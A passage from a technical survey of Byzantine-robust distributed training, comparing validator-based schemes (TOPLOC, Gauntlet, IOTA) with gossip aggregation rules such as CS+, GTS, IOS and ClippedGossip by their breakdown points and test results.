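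Trusted validators check a random sample of the submissions. Each contributor must supply a compact record of the model's internal calculations, and the validator repeats the calculations to check the record. This is practical because processing a finished text is up to a hundred times faster than generating it. *TOPLOC* (2025) presents the method and reports that it detected every unauthorised change to the model, prompt or numerical precision in its tests, with no false alarms. The record is 258 bytes for every 32 tokens (word fragments) of text.

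Other checks are meant to stop contributors from saving effort. A formula assigns the problems, so contributors can't choose easy ones, and an answer may stop early only if the model gave stopping a probability above 10 per cent. A contributor whose submission fails is fined and loses its place. Contributors also report the rewards for their answers, but these are checked only against set bounds, so the check would miss a false reward within them.

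Other projects accept gradients from strangers and score them. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, introduced a system called Gauntlet and used it to train a model with 1.2 billion parameters, paying contributors in cryptocurrency tokens according to the value of their work. Covenant-72B, with 72 billion parameters, used the same system in 2026. Every participant downloads the same selected contributions, and a validator decides which ones to select:

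- It measures the model's loss on a small batch of data before and after applying a contribution.
- It compares the improvement on the data assigned to that contributor with the improvement on other data. If the contribution helps more on the other data, the score is negative, which discourages copying someone else's work.
- It keeps a running rating of each contributor, so that one lucky batch does not decide the outcome.

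The participants then scale the selected contributions relative to their median length and average them. Like clipping, scaling prevents a single contributor from dominating the average by sending a very large contribution. The loss test goes further than a distance filter because it checks whether a contribution improves the model. But it uses only small batches of ordinary text, so a backdoor triggered by a rare phrase might pass. The scheme also depends on an honest validator, although gossip was meant to remove the need for one.

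These projects relied on admission control, recomputation, scoring and financial incentives rather than the gossip rules from the earlier sections, and the open runs all had validators with special authority. It is also hard to infer from their success what fraction of attackers they can tolerate, because nobody sets the number of attackers in an open run. In BTARD's tests, by contrast, the researchers knew that 7 of 16 devices were attacking.

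*Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (2025) describes an earlier competition on Bittensor, the blockchain network that also hosted Covenant-72B. Because the competition paid only for the best model, participants had an incentive to hoard their models instead of sharing progress. In IOTA's design, validators continually measure each participant's contribution and pay in proportion to the work done.

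## The rules compared on the same networks

Validators can recompute gradients only if they can see the data, and Giskard's cryptography is too slow for large models. Devices that use neither method depend on their aggregation rule, and the choice of rule depends on how many Byzantine neighbours each rule can withstand. Gaucher and colleagues express several guarantees in terms of the Byzantine weight b and the algebraic connectivity μ₂ of the honest subgraph, so the guarantees can be compared.

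### How many Byzantine devices each guarantee covers

The table applies these conditions to four networks with unit weights, where h is the number of honest devices.

| Rule | Condition | 100 devices, all linked | Two cliques of 13 (μ₂ = 16) | Ring of ten (μ₂ ≈ 0.38) | Large random network, 16 honest links each (μ₂ ≈ 8.25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit for any rule | 2b < μ₂ | 33 | 7 | 0 | 4 |
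| CS+ | 4b < μ₂ | 19 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| GTS | 8b < μ₂ | 11 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| IOS | 8b√h ≤ μ₂ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The column for 100 devices gives the total number of Byzantine devices. The other three columns give the number of Byzantine neighbours each honest device may have, and their network descriptions cover only the honest devices. In the two-clique network, each honest device is linked to the 12 others in its clique and to eight in the other clique.

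The poster *A Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip*, by Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, describes the breakdown point of CS+ as optimal up to a factor of two. Among 100 devices the gap is smaller, 19 for CS+ against 33, because each extra Byzantine device replaces an honest one, which also lowers μ₂. The more precise condition for unit weights, 4b − 2 < μ₂, raises the figures for CS+ to 20 on the complete network and 4 on the two cliques.

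The figure for IOS is higher than Wu and colleagues' own theorem supports, since that theorem does not cover even one Byzantine device among 100. Because of the factor √h, the guarantee for IOS also covers a smaller share of attackers as a complete network grows, while the shares for CS+ and GTS stay the same.

On the ring, a single Byzantine neighbour rules out every guarantee based on b and μ₂, but some such rings can still be defended. If one Byzantine device is linked to all ten honest ones, for example, devices that know the layout can defend themselves by sending each message along three separate routes.

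The random network tolerates fewer Byzantine neighbours than a fully connected network with the same number of links per device. If every device has d honest links chosen at random, μ₂ is close to d − 2√(d − 1) when the network is large, and no other large network with d links per device has a noticeably higher value. With 16 links, this gives 8.25, so the limit is four Byzantine neighbours and CS+ covers two. Seventeen honest devices that are all linked to each other also have 16 links each, but their μ₂ is 17, so the limit is eight and CS+ covers four. In the large network, information has to pass through many devices to reach everyone, and attackers can interfere at each step. A guarantee of this kind needs at least seven honest links per device there to cover even one Byzantine neighbour.

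The table omits some guarantees because they concern a different outcome. On a complete network of 100 devices, W-MSR tolerates 24 Byzantine devices, more than CS+, but it guarantees only that the honest devices agree on a value within the range of their original values, which may be far from the mean of those values. MoNNA's main theorem covers nine Byzantine devices, but it guarantees successful training and allows for missing messages.

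### Why ClippedGossip has no number

He and colleagues prove their guarantee for Byzantine weights up to the order of γ², the squared spectral gap, without specifying the constant. For networks in which every honest device has the same number of honest neighbours, Gaucher and colleagues translate the condition into roughly

cb ≤ κμ₂,

where κ is the eigenvalue ratio and c is a constant that they call large. On the two-clique network, κμ₂ is about 10.3. If c were 1, the condition would allow ten Byzantine neighbours, which is impossible because the limit is seven. If c were 4, it would allow two, and if c were 11, none.

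The robust gossip framework does give a guarantee for the oracle version of ClippedGossip, with the same proven constant as GTS. This guarantee would cover 11 devices in the complete network and one neighbour in the two-clique network, but only with a threshold that devices cannot compute. Gaucher and colleagues note that only the oracle threshold minimises their bound on the error, so the same argument gives a weaker bound for the adaptive threshold.

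### Progress within the guarantee

Two rules with guarantees on the same network can still differ in how quickly they are sure to reduce the error. On the two cliques with one Byzantine neighbour per device, a round of GTS is guaranteed to remove at least 32 per cent of the squared error, and a round of CS+ at least 48 per cent. With seven Byzantine neighbours per device, even an ideal rule with ρ = 1 would be guaranteed to remove only 8 per cent, so a network close to the limit may need many rounds.

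### The head-to-head tests

Gaucher and colleagues compared CS+, GTS, IOS and the adaptive version of ClippedGossip under tuned versions of four attacks: A Little Is Enough, Fall of Empires, dissensus and spectral heterogeneity. All four rules used momentum, including IOS, which Wu and colleagues had designed without it. This makes the comparison fairer than earlier ones in which only some methods used momentum.

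| Test | Honest devices | Byzantine neighbours of each | Rounds | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging, two cliques | 26 | varied | 100 | 6 |
| MNIST, two cliques | 26 | 1 to 11 | 300 | 1 |
| Averaging, random networks | 20 | 4 | 100 | 6 |
| MNIST, random networks | 20 | 4 or 3 | 200 or 300 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10, two smaller cliques | 16 | 1 or 3 | 5,000 | 1 |

Where the table gives two numbers, the paper's description of the experiment gives the first and its list of settings gives the second.

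The two-clique network is the honest part of the network from the impossibility proof. In the averaging test, the models in one clique start near one point and those in the other start near a second point ten units away. Scatter within the cliques makes up only about 4 per cent of the initial squared error. A rule that brings each clique to agreement but leaves each clique's average unchanged would therefore keep about 96 per cent of the error.

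On MNIST, the spectral attack disrupted ClippedGossip, GTS and IOS more than the dissensus or A Little Is Enough attacks did, while CS+ was highly resilient. Gaucher and colleagues conclude that their theory correctly ranks the existing methods' breakdown points, and that nearest-neighbour averaging, which GTS extends to sparse networks, fails before the limit. They present the results mainly as curves and give few exact points of failure.

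The lead of CS+ over ClippedGossip is uncertain. In a February 2025 version of their paper, Gaucher and colleagues ran the MNIST test on the same honest network but with less varied data (a Dirichlet parameter of 5 instead of 1), and repeated each run five times. CS+ and ClippedGossip performed similarly in that test with up to eight Byzantine neighbours, which covers the whole range in which any guarantee is possible. The final version shows a clearer difference, but from a single run. More varied data may give CS+ a real advantage, or the difference may be partly chance.

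The earlier version also contains a harder CIFAR-10 test, with 26 honest devices and five Byzantine neighbours each. Gaucher and colleagues report that GTS failed under the spectral attack and that both CS+ and ClippedGossip failed under Fall of Empires. Five Byzantine neighbours is more than the guarantee for CS+ covers on this network but below the limit of seven, so CS+'s failure fits the theory. It still shows that CS+ is not the safest rule against every attack. Fall of Empires pushes all honest devices in the same direction, so the damage appears in their mean, whereas the spectral attack drives the two cliques apart. This test also had only one run.

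For the final version, Gaucher and colleagues replaced it with a test on two cliques of eight honest devices, where each device has six links to the other clique and μ₂ is 12. The conflicting settings matter here because they determine whether the curves test both rules within their guarantees. With one Byzantine neighbour, CS+ and GTS are both within their guarantees. With three, GTS is outside its guarantee and CS+ is exactly at the point where its published condition stops guaranteeing progress, although the closer count still covers this case.

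On the random networks, Gaucher and colleagues kept the number of Byzantine neighbours fixed and varied the links between honest devices, from about a quarter of all possible links to all of them. With four Byzantine neighbours, the limit requires μ₂ to be above 8, CS+ requires more than 16, and GTS requires more than 32. A network of 20 honest devices cannot have a μ₂ above 20, so the guarantee for GTS does not apply even when all of them are linked. For the CS+ guarantee to apply, every honest device must be linked to at least 17 of the other 19. Most of this test therefore falls outside the guarantees. Gaucher and colleagues also smoothed the averaging curves over four points, which could hide a sudden failure.

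All these networks are small, with at most 26 honest devices. The tests also gave the rules information that real devices would lack. Each device knew how many of its neighbours were Byzantine, and the three rules other than IOS used a step size based on the largest eigenvalue of the honest subgraph.

### Where the rules fail on the two cliques

A rule can keep working well past the point where its guarantee ends. Suppose all devices in one clique of the two-clique network hold 1 and those in the other hold −1. For a device holding 1, eight of the honest differences are 2 and twelve are 0, so the correct sum is 16. The table shows how far Byzantine neighbours can push the sum down under three of the rules. A positive sum moves the device towards the other clique, zero leaves it where it is, and a negative sum moves it away.

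| Byzantine neighbours | CS+ | GTS | Adaptive ClippedGossip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 12 | 10.3 |
| 2 | 12 | 8 | 8.0 |
| 3 | 10 | 4 | 6.2 |
| 4 | 8 | 0 | 4.7 |
| 5 | 0 | −4 | 3.4 |
| 6 | 0 | −8 | 2.1 |
| 7 | 0 | −12 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 0 | −16 | 0 |

Each rule has a different weakness:

- Under CS+ with up to four Byzantine neighbours, the eight honest differences keep the threshold at 2, so each attacker can subtract at most 2. With five, the tenth-longest difference sets the threshold. The attackers send the device its own model, the threshold falls to zero, and the device stops moving.
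- Under GTS, each attacker reports a difference just shorter than 2 in the opposite direction. The rule then discards an honest difference and keeps the false one, so each attacker lowers the sum by almost 4.
- Under ClippedGossip, the attackers do best by sending very long differences in the opposite direction. With b attackers, the rule shortens each of these to √(32/b), which leaves a sum of 16 − √(32b).

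GTS is guaranteed to work with at most one Byzantine neighbour, but from this starting point it still brings the cliques together with three. Its constant ρ = 4 describes a device with only b honest neighbours whose models differ from its own, in which case GTS may discard all of those models. Here eight honest neighbours have differing models, and GTS keeps some of them. Because ρ bounds the worst case at a single device, a condition derived from it can be too strict for a whole network.

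For CS+, the closer count guarantees progress with four Byzantine neighbours, and the rule stalls with five. The guarantee also ends where stalling begins for any other number of links between the cliques. If each device has k links to the other clique, μ₂ is 2k, and CS+ can stall as soon as 2b exceeds k. A better proof therefore could not extend the guarantee for CS+ in terms of b and μ₂, so getting closer to the limit requires a different rule.

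ClippedGossip has no guarantee with its adaptive threshold, but in this example it moves in the right direction with up to seven attackers, right up to the limit, so it would rank first by breakdown point. But with up to four attackers, CS+ preserves much more of the honest sum. The example covers only one round from one starting position, and ClippedGossip may fail earlier from a different one.

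CS+ and GTS also fail differently, which matters in training. With five or more attackers, CS+ leaves the cliques where they were. Under GTS, five attackers can push the cliques about 16 per cent further apart in every round, at the step size used in the tests. Two stalled groups can each still learn from their own data, but models that keep moving apart may become useless.

A curve of the error against the number of attackers gives more information than a single breakdown point, as does a breakdown function of the kind Le Caillec and colleagues use for rankings. But exact values can be hard to compute. Le Caillec and colleagues compare their function to an election's margin of victory, the fewest votes that must change to produce a different winner. Finding that margin is NP-complete for some voting rules, and they suspect the same of computing the breakdown function in general.

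### Comparisons by other groups

Comparisons by other researchers are scarce, and most come from groups that propose a rival method. For example, El Mrini and colleagues, who proposed RPEL, found it more accurate in their test than CS+, GTS and adaptive ClippedGossip. Two of them, Farhadkhani and Guerraoui, had also helped develop nearest-neighbour averaging.

Unlike Gaucher and colleagues, El Mrini and colleagues generate the whole network with the Byzantine devices already in it, so some honest devices have several Byzantine neighbours and others have none. They consider this more realistic than building the honest subgraph first and then attaching attackers to it.

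It also makes b harder to choose, because b has to cover the honest device with the most Byzantine neighbours. If ten of 100 devices are Byzantine and each device has 15 random neighbours, that device usually has four or five Byzantine neighbours. CS+ would clip at the tenth-longest of a device's 15 differences with b = 5, but at the 14th-longest with RPEL's limit b̂ = 7, the kind of value that El Mrini and colleagues used.

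El Mrini and colleagues say that even b̂ is safe only if the attackers' positions are random. If attackers can choose their positions, b has to equal the total number of Byzantine devices, which they say greatly reduces performance. In the example, b would be 10, and CS+ would set its threshold using the 20th-longest difference. Since there are only 15 differences, it would have no positive threshold, and the devices would stop learning from each other.

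Other groups have also seen rules work beyond their guarantees. Training with GRANITE still converged with up to 30 per cent Byzantine devices. Wu and colleagues found that IOS withstood six attackers alongside 20 honest devices, but their tests did not include the spectral attack, which disrupted IOS in the later comparison.
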